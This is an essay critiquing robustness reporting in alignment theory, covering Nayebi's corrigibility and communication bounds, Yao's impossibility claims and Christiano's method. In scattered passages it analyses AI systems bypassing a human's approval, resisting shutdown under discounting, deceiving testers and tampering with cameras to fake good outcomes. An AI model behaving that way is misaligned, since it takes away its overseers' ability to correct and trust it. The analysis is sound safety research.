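Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation. A group of N agents, some human and some AI, has to agree on M objectives, each of which gives every state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, for each objective, the expected scores of every two agents are very likely to be within ε of each other. The main theorem is that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any way of communicating needs at least on the order of

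$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon) \text{ bits.}$$

The agents in this theorem are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and exchange messages without noise. Nayebi points out that the task can only be harder for real agents, so the lower bound still holds when these assumptions fail. A table in the paper compares the framework with seven earlier ones and shows which assumptions each can do without. The table is close to an assumption list, and few papers have anything like it.

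Nayebi also proves that agents with limited computing power eventually agree even if their messages are noisy. In the limitations section, he reports that the result needs a smooth kind of noise, and that uniform noise, for example, "does not suffice". This counts as a fragility statement, but it leaves unclear whether agreement fails under uniform noise or only the proof does.

The weak point is the phrase "for some objectives and starting beliefs". The theorem combines the best possible agents with the worst possible problem. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", but this follows only if human values resemble the hard case and are extremely numerous. For two agents, a thousand values and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, or roughly a page of text, ignoring a constant factor. Nayebi notes that the number of bits becomes exponential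 if nearly every state of the world needs its own objective, but doesn't show that human values are like this.

The objectives may overlap instead. Suppose the thousand objectives are known weighted averages of ten basic ones. Agents whose expectations are within ε on each of the ten are then within ε on all thousand, so the cost depends on only ten objectives. The theorem is still true, but its lesson about human values depends on the untested assumption that these don't overlap much.

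Nayebi's claim that reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what people wanted) is "globally inevitable" has a similar gap. One result behind it concerns agents who learn about each other by sampling. In the construction, two agents' beliefs differ by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the number of states, and finding the difference takes exponentially many samples. But a difference that small changes the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 by at most the same amount. Agents who tolerate a gap of 1% could ignore it, unless the rare state is a catastrophe that deserves more weight than its probability suggests. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate oversight on the situations that matter most for safety, fits this narrower reading.

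### Corrigibility guarantees

In a companion paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an assistant five separate scores, in decreasing order of weight: deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal assistant in a one-round game waits for approval, tells the truth and minimizes side effects.

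| Assumption dropped | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The human sees everything relevant | The assistant defers | Survives |
| The human is rational | The assistant defers | Survives |
| The human switches it off whenever she expects that to be better | The human benefits | Fails, with a counterexample |
| The learned scores are exact | The assistant behaves safely for one round | Survives up to a stated bound |
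| There is only one round | The assistant behaves safely | Survives up to a bound that the paper doesn't state |

Nayebi reports the first two verdicts in a remark directly after the theorem and explains that they hold because the proof uses only the scores and their weights. This is a good example for other authors to follow.

The counterexample in the third row is also good practice. The action is worth −2 to the human, switching off is worth −1, and she approves everything. The assistant obeys perfectly and she ends up with −2, so an obedient assistant can still do harm. But the example violates two conditions of the guarantee of benefit at once, that she chooses carefully and that switching off is worth at least zero on average. Changing one at a time shows that the guarantee needs both. If switching off is worth 0 but she still approves everything, she gets −2. If switching off is worth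 −1 and she chooses carefully, she gets −1.

The verdict in the fourth row depends on what "error" means, and for average error it is "fails". In the abstract, Nayebi describes the error in the learned scores as a mean-squared error, an average, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible history. The difference matters because the assistant looks for high scores. Suppose the true combined score lies between 0 and 1, and the learned version is exact except that it overrates one odd way of bypassing the human by 2. If this case makes up one in a million training examples, the mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but the assistant will bypass her in this way whenever it can.

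When there are many rounds, the result depends on the discount factor γ. Let Δ be the smallest amount by which a violation lowers the assistant's score in a single round, and B_max the highest score possible in a round. The theorem for many rounds assumes that

$$\Delta > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}.$$

Nayebi acknowledges in an appendix that once γ reaches 1/2, increasing the weight on deference can't satisfy this condition for violations of deference. But the condition must also hold for side effects, where it fails at a much lower γ. The loss from a side effect is less than the fourth weight, while B_max is more than the sum of the first four weights, none of which is smaller than the fourth. B_max is therefore more than four times Δ, which forces γ below 1/9. Adding the condition for deference lowers the limit to 1/11. The theorem therefore covers only assistants that value the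 next round at less than a tenth of the present one, but designers typically use values of γ such as 0.9 or 0.99.

Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards when γ is large, but clipping the total score doesn't help this proof. If every round's score lies between −b and b, correcting a violation gains at most 2b. Once γ reaches 1/2, the allowance for later losses is at least 2b, so the gain can't exceed it.

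The guarantee can fail when γ is outside its limit, so the limit doesn't only reflect a pessimistic proof. The deference score is +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off, and 0 otherwise, so presumably it is 0 in every round after a shutdown. Suppose the human will shut the assistant down for good if it asks today, but will approve everything from tomorrow on if it acts today. With γ = 0.9 and a long horizon, asking gives a deference score of 1 and nothing afterwards, while acting gives −1 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Penalties on the other safety scores could reduce this to about 6, so the assistant acts if the task reward is negligible.

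The same incentive prevented deference in Freedman and Gleave's repeated game. A designer could remove it by continuing to award the deference score after a human-ordered shutdown. The agent would then earn 10 for asking and 8 for acting.

### *The Alignment Trap*

Yao lists the four main assumptions in a box before the theorems, where readers can easily find them, and devotes a section to the most disputable one, that safety means safety on every possible input. Yao argues that a capable system will seek out the edge cases that testers miss, and may deceive testers by behaving well in tests. These arguments support the assumption but don't show what happens to the theorems without it, so the verdict is still "untested".

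The first of Yao's five arguments has a more basic problem. Its theorem is about neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. According to the theorem, the networks that are safe by some margin have zero volume among all possible networks.

A single unit is enough for a counterexample. Suppose it outputs max(0, x + w), where the input x lies between 0 and 1 and any positive output is harmful. If the parameter w is −1.1, the output is zero for every input in that range. An input would have to exceed 1.1 to cause harm, so the safety margin is 0.1. Every w below −1.1 is at least as safe, so the safe values of w form an infinitely long interval.

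The proof wrongly assumes that a tiny change to any safe network can make it unsafe. This is true only of networks at the edge of the safe region. Yao notes in the same proof that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, which implies that a network with margin to spare stays safe under small enough changes.

Yao also sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing harm. Yao presents this as support for the theorem. But random sampling would almost certainly find nothing in a set with zero volume, so the experiment supports only the weaker claim that random parameters rarely produce a fairly safe policy.

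Yao calls the five arguments independent, but a theorem in the statistical argument assumes that safe policies have zero probability, and this assumption rests partly on the geometric theorem. The training argument needs a stronger assumption, that the safe set is too thin for a path to hit. Zero volume isn't enough, because an infinitely thin sheet hung across a room has zero volume, yet anyone crossing the room hits it. Yao lists the stronger assumption as an axiom in an appendix but treats it in the main text as something the earlier theorems established. An assumption list would show readers how much depends on the first theorem.

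### Signs of an empty section

Even a long robustness section is uninformative if the author varies only assumptions that couldn't have mattered. For example, Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, then extends this to any error tolerance below 1/2^m, where m is the number of input bits. But 1/2^m is the smallest possible nonzero error rate, so a policy with a lower rate makes no errors, and the extended theorem covers exactly the same policies as the original.

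Yao expects society to demand an error rate of one in a billion and says this falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. But the range the proof covers shrinks as the inputs get longer. One in a billion is already outside it at 30 bits, and at 29 bits a computer could check all 537 million inputs. For longer inputs, about 3 billion random tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a billion on inputs like those tested. Yao's objection about edge cases would still apply, so the relaxation worth studying is from every input to typical inputs.

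Another sign is the phrase "future work" used in place of a verdict. In the corrigibility paper, no choice of weights satisfies the theorem's conditions once γ reaches 1/11. Nayebi makes this sound like a tuning problem by listing as a future direction a scheme that widens the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1. It would be more informative to write, "The theorem requires γ below 1/11, and our proof does not cover larger values," and then give the plan for future work.

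A bound can also be too loose to matter, which readers often can't see until someone puts in numbers. Nayebi proves that an assistant with slightly wrong scores, or one that plans slightly badly, has a bounded probability of misbehaving over many rounds. The bound multiplies the error by

$$1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}},$$

where T is the number of rounds. The terms grow because a violation in a late round costs the assistant very little after discounting, so even a nearly optimal assistant might commit one. With γ at its limit of 1/11, ten rounds give a factor of about 2.6 billion, and a smaller γ makes it larger. Unless the error is less than about one part in 2.6 billion of the weight on side effects, the bound on the probability is above 1 and rules nothing out.

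The same theorem is supposed to ensure that the human is better off than if she had switched the assistant off at the start. Let B be the largest possible task payoff in a round and g the lowest average payoff in any safe situation. Even if the assistant makes no errors, the guaranteed benefit is the discounted sum of g − B over all rounds. Since g can't be larger than B, the guarantee is never positive, and it reaches zero only if every safe situation has an average payoff of B and the assistant makes no errors. If switching off were worth exactly zero, as in the original off-switch game, the calculation would start from g instead of g − B, and the guarantee could be useful.

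In the paper on lower bounds, Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched, up to polynomial terms, and suggests using them to set governance thresholds. For ten agents, one objective and tolerances of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the general lower bound is about 330 bits and one term of the upper bound is 100 billion messages, so a regulator couldn't choose a threshold from that range.

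Nayebi also illustrates the effect of limited computing power with a figure of more than 10 to the power 10¹³ steps for just two agents. This is an upper bound for one method, and another might need far fewer.

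## Why robustness sections are rare in alignment theory

No one seems to have published a count of robustness sections in alignment papers. The claim that theorists seldom write them rests on the papers people happen to have read, which are never a random sample. The off-switch literature is especially unrepresentative, because so much of it consists of theorists changing one another's assumptions.

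The nearest thing to a count is in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), for which Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of careful reporting. Nine had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risks. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The only four that reported worst-case or adversarial results were the four about adversarial testing or robustness. Navaie coded the papers alone and calls the results indicative, and a larger study is under way. The sample has no category for theory, so it supports only a guess that theorists may often mention limitations but rarely test them.

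A proper count could start with 40 randomly chosen works that prove a theorem and draw a lesson about real AI systems. The sample should include preprints and forum posts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of the field, left both out and acknowledges that it missed a significant part of the research as a result. The comparison group would be 40 economic theory papers from the same years, since theorists, unlike empirical economists, have no data from which to re-estimate their results.

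A paper would qualify if it changed at least one assumption of its main theorem and gave a proof, bound, calculation or counterexample for the changed version. A sentence about future work wouldn't count. Two people should code each paper independently, using a rule they published beforehand, and record separately whether the paper reports any failure. If the true shares were 20% in alignment and 50% in economics, a study of this size would detect the gap about four times in five. If none of the 40 alignment papers qualified, the true share would probably be below 9%.

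The same study could help explain why robustness sections are rare. Coders could compare each published paper with its first public version to see what the authors added during review. They could also include machine learning theory papers unrelated to alignment as a third group. If those papers omit robustness sections just as often, the cause probably isn't specific to alignment.

### Short reviews and page limits

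Economists often add extensions because a referee asked for them. *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (Ellison, 2002) reports that top economics journals typically took six to nine months to accept a paper in the early 1970s and about two years by the late 1990s. Most of the added time came from more and larger revisions. At the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the average number of revisions per paper rose from 0.6 in 1960 to 2.0 in 1997. A companion paper, *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* (Ellison, 2002), describes what referees ask for in these rounds, including more general theorems, robustness checks on empirical findings and answers to related questions.

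Authors at computer science conferences get much less time and space. AISTATS, a machine learning conference, limits the main text of 2027 submissions to eight pages. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, decides on papers three months after the submission deadline. An author who learns during review that she should relax an assumption may have only weeks to do it. Some conferences are moving towards the journals' practice. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, announce that their conference on fairness and accountability will combine authors' replies to reviewers with revisions of the paper.

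Page limits alone are a weak explanation. AISTATS lets authors attach supplementary material, and a table of relaxations would fit there. Forum posts have no page limit and still rarely include such a table. Forum posts also have no referees. Readers may object in the comments, as they did to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, but the author doesn't have to satisfy them before publishing.

Long reviews aren't necessary for such sections either. Solow's growth paper, which has sections on extensions and qualifications, appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1956. By Ellison's figures, the journal in 1960 accepted papers in under four months on average and rarely asked for a revision first. Solow wasn't a typical author, though, and Ellison notes that sections on extensions have become more common since.

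A longer wait doesn't seem to improve papers by itself. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2024) found in *Publishing Economics* that an additional round of resubmission at top journals led to more citations, but extra time at the journal didn't, and papers whose authors took longer had less impact. Citations don't measure robustness, but the pattern suggests that alignment venues could adopt the referees' requests without the two-year delay.

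Ellison could not trace most of the slowdown to observable changes in the profession and suggested that norms may have drifted. In his model, referees slightly overrate their own papers, so they overestimate the standard journals hold them to and apply that inflated standard to other people's papers. Editors have to fill their pages, so they accept some papers the referees thought too weak. Those papers tend to have modest ideas and exhaustive revisions, so the referees conclude that the field cares more about revisions than they had thought, and they ask for more next time.

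If this is right, economists may have picked up much of their habit of writing robustness sections without deciding that it was worth the effort. The habit could still be useful, but alignment theorists can't justify adopting it just by pointing out that economists have it. If referees judged their own papers accurately, the model would allow many norms to persist, including one in which authors spend most of their time on new ideas.

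### What reviewers ask for and reward

Conferences can quickly change what authors report by requiring it. ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language technology, made a limitations section mandatory in 2022 and 2023. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) examined the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule and found that only 95, or 0.6%, lacked the section. They collected 16,067 limitations sections from 2020 to 2025, which implies by subtraction that only about 200 predate the rule.

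A mandatory section can still contain very little. Thaeprasit and colleagues needed separate categories for passages that describe future work or praise the method's strengths instead of stating a limitation. A rule for alignment papers would have to require something more specific, such as one breakdown point or one counterexample.

Authors may also fear that disclosing limitations will get their papers rejected. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) developed *REAL ML*, a set of exercises for identifying limitations, with the help of 30 researchers, many of whom saw a stigma in disclosing limitations. Smith and colleagues also note that reviewers tend to favour general results, which encourages authors to overstate their claims. The study offers little evidence about theorists, because it recruited through social media and only one of the 26 people interviewed listed learning theory as a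 speciality.

At the time of that study, no major machine learning venue required a limitations section. NeurIPS now asks every author whether the paper discusses its limitations, and nine of Navaie's ten papers discussed theirs. Fear evidently doesn't stop authors from admitting in general terms that a result has limits, but it could still discourage an author from calculating that her robot stops deferring at an error rate of 1.2%.

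*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes the related problem of "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress readers rather than to clarify. When Lipton was a student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. Another example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It includes a convergence theorem for convex problems, where any local minimum is also a global one, although the paper is mainly about non-convex problems. Other researchers later found the proof to be wrong.

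Mathiness explains why papers leave out small counterexamples better than it explains why they leave out successful generalizations. A reviewer who likes equations should welcome a theorem that holds under weaker assumptions, since it usually needs a longer proof. The same reviewer could find the File Deletion Game, a table with four numbers, too elementary to add to a paper. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that a thin pool of reviewers and misaligned incentives may be to blame for mathiness, but say the causes are uncertain.

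Many authors will improve a paper if someone asks. In 2024, NeurIPS authors could try an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors submitted 234 papers to it. Of the 78 who answered a survey afterwards, over 70% found the assistant useful, and 35 described specific changes they would make. These volunteers were probably keener than most authors. Their most common complaint was that the assistant made mistakes.

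Goldberg and colleagues also found that an author could get better scores by having an AI system rewrite the justifications with invented content. This would easily fool an assistant that only asked whether a paper discusses robustness. The assistant would be harder to fool if it asked for a counterexample, because a short program can check the counterexample's arithmetic.

### Saving a relaxation for the next paper

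A theorist who finds a good way to relax an assumption can publish it separately. Since 2016, at least eight papers and posts have changed an assumption of the off-switch game. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original paper, also co-wrote one with Garber and colleagues about eight years later in which the human and the robot can see different things.

Nothing suggests that anyone held that result back. The redundancy condition and the counterexamples took real work, and probably nobody had them in 2016. Economists have the same incentive to split their work into several papers, but an economics referee can make the extension a condition of publication.

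The incentive also can't explain why authors leave out the smallest checks. The breakdown point for the cost of asking takes one line to derive. That is too little for a separate paper, so the author would lose nothing by including it in the first one.

However, when relaxations are spread over several papers, someone who reads only the original won't learn that private information can break the theorem, because that result came later. Separate papers also tend to relax assumptions one at a time, which can hide failures that appear only in combination, such as the earlier one with human error and a cost of asking. Tong's model is an exception because it combines several changes.

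NeurIPS now also lets authors submit a paper as a negative result, and tells reviewers that such a paper need not propose a remedy. But the finding has to be surprising and important to the community. That requirement would allow a counterexample to a famous theorem but exclude most of the rows in an assumption list, which are useful mainly to people who want to apply that particular result.

### No data on advanced systems

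Theorists can reasonably object that nobody knows which values to test for, say, how confident a future robot will be that its action is good, or how often it will see something its operators can't. Navaie points out that alignment researchers have no records of past failures for estimating probabilities, no clear list of the ways a system could fail, and no stable conditions for measurement.

The lack of data is a strong objection to some robustness tests. For example, the share of random games in which deference fails depends on how the author draws the games, and without data any choice is arbitrary. The objection is much weaker against breakdown points, because an author can derive the condition e ≤ L/(G + L) without knowing any real error rates, and a company can put in its own numbers later. Counterexamples don't need data either.

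Researchers can also measure some of these quantities today. The human in the off-switch game is an ordinary person, so a company could record how often its operators approve the wrong action and how long they take to answer. These numbers may change as AI systems propose actions that are harder to judge, but they are a better starting point than an arbitrary 1% or 10%.

Economists often work without good data too. Solow didn't need to know the true returns to capital to show that some growth models break down if returns are even slightly above constant.

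Some relaxations, such as Tong's full model, are mathematically hard. An author who gets stuck on one can say so in a sentence.

### When an untested idealization is defensible

Some theorists argue that a field should begin with simple theorems and refine them later. A theorem can be useful even if its assumptions are false. If someone proved that a program accepts correction in a world governed by Newton's laws, that would be some evidence that it also does so in the real world, where those laws are only approximately true. Simple results are also easier to build on. The original off-switch game would probably have attracted fewer extensions if it had included private information, a penalty for asking the human, and repeated rounds from the start.

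This is a good reason to publish a simple theorem without testing every assumption, provided the author says which ones are untested and draws no firm lesson about real systems. It is less persuasive when authors advise designers, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do, because readers may act on the advice before anyone has refined the model.

It is also a poor excuse for omitting a check that takes one line. Suppose a theorist assumes that training adjusts a system in infinitely small steps, and proves that a single parameter x always settles at its best value, 0. Her measure of error is kx²/2, where k is a positive constant. Real training takes steps of some finite size η, and each step changes x to

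$$(1-\eta k)\,x.$$

The parameter settles at 0 only if ηk is below 2. With k = 10 and η = 0.25, it overshoots and ends up 50% farther from 0 after every step. The simplification is reasonable, but the theorist could have reported its breakdown point, η = 0.2, without making the paper noticeably longer.

Other theorists defend idealized models as a way to study the worst case. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes alternating between proposing a training method and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an AI system that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the method. In his first example, people train an AI system by rating videos of the futures it predicts. The system then finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, because the faked video looks better than any real outcome.

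Christiano's procedure is a search for counterexamples, and he also tests the counterexamples. One counterexample was a story about a system that simulates the world atom by atom. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself. He revised the story, but the problem remained. When a story contradicts something people know about the world, he recommends stating exactly which assumption rules it out, which in effect adds a row to the assumption list.

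Worst-case reasoning can make some tests unnecessary. If a proof covers everything a neural network might learn, the author doesn't need to know what networks usually learn. But a proof can cover the worst case for one assumption and depend completely on another. The off-switch theorem holds for every belief with a finite average, but if the human makes any errors, a sufficiently confident robot won't wait for the human's decision. Readers who care about the worst case should want the paper to report that dependence.

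Christiano also answers the objection that his imagined systems are much simpler than real ones. He doubts that a method that fails for simple systems will work for complex ones, and thinks it more plausible that a method could work for simple systems but fail for complex ones. By this reasoning, a counterexample in a toy model deserves more weight than a guarantee in the same model. Theorists misapply the argument when they use it to defend an untested guarantee.

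He doesn't expect a proof of safety, either. At best, he expects convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, followed by a great deal of practical work. He also expects to need experiments to measure some quantities, such as whether a safe method costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an unsafe one. A paper that follows this approach should describe the failed attempts, because they are most of the evidence for its method.

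### What cheap AI-written mathematics changes

With AI systems, relaxations take much less work to check. The assumption list for the off-switch game has eleven rows, which give 11 single relaxations and 55 pairs. Few theorists would have worked through all 66 by hand, but an author can now ask an AI system to attempt a proof or a counterexample for each. A referee can do the same during a three-month review, without waiting for a revision. Mathematical difficulty is therefore much less of an excuse for leaving relaxations out. The author still has to decide which ones are realistic and check that the formal version of each matches what she meant.

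It has also become easier to produce theorems that nobody understands well. The STOC 2027 committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools make it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or why it is studied. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. The public list shows 1,665, even though the rules limit each author to five. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000 submissions in a year.

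If the number of papers grows faster than the number of reviewers, each paper gets less attention, and the reviewer shortage that worried Lipton and Steinhardt gets worse. Authors who don't understand their own proofs are also less likely to notice an assumption inside a definition, or to know which assumption will fail first in a real system.

STOC lets authors and reviewers use AI as long as they disclose it. In return, authors must make their submissions public under their own names and supply a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The committee calls these policies experiments, and there is no evidence yet on how well they work.

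The video should cover the problem, its context, the main ideas of the proof and the technical difficulties. The instructions don't require authors to explain what happens when an assumption fails. That is reasonable for most work in theoretical computer science, where the theorem is often the whole contribution. An alignment conference that copied the rule could also ask which assumption is least likely to hold in a real system and what happens to the result without it. Someone who understands the off-switch proof could answer in a minute. But an author could memorize an answer written by an AI system, so live questions would be a better test than a recording.

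Selective reporting is easy when relaxations take little effort to run. An author could run all 66, find that 20 fail, and describe only ones that don't. STOC requires authors to post each paper on a public preprint server before the submission deadline, in the same version that reviewers receive. If alignment conferences did this and asked authors to list their planned relaxations in that version, readers could see which ones the final paper left out.
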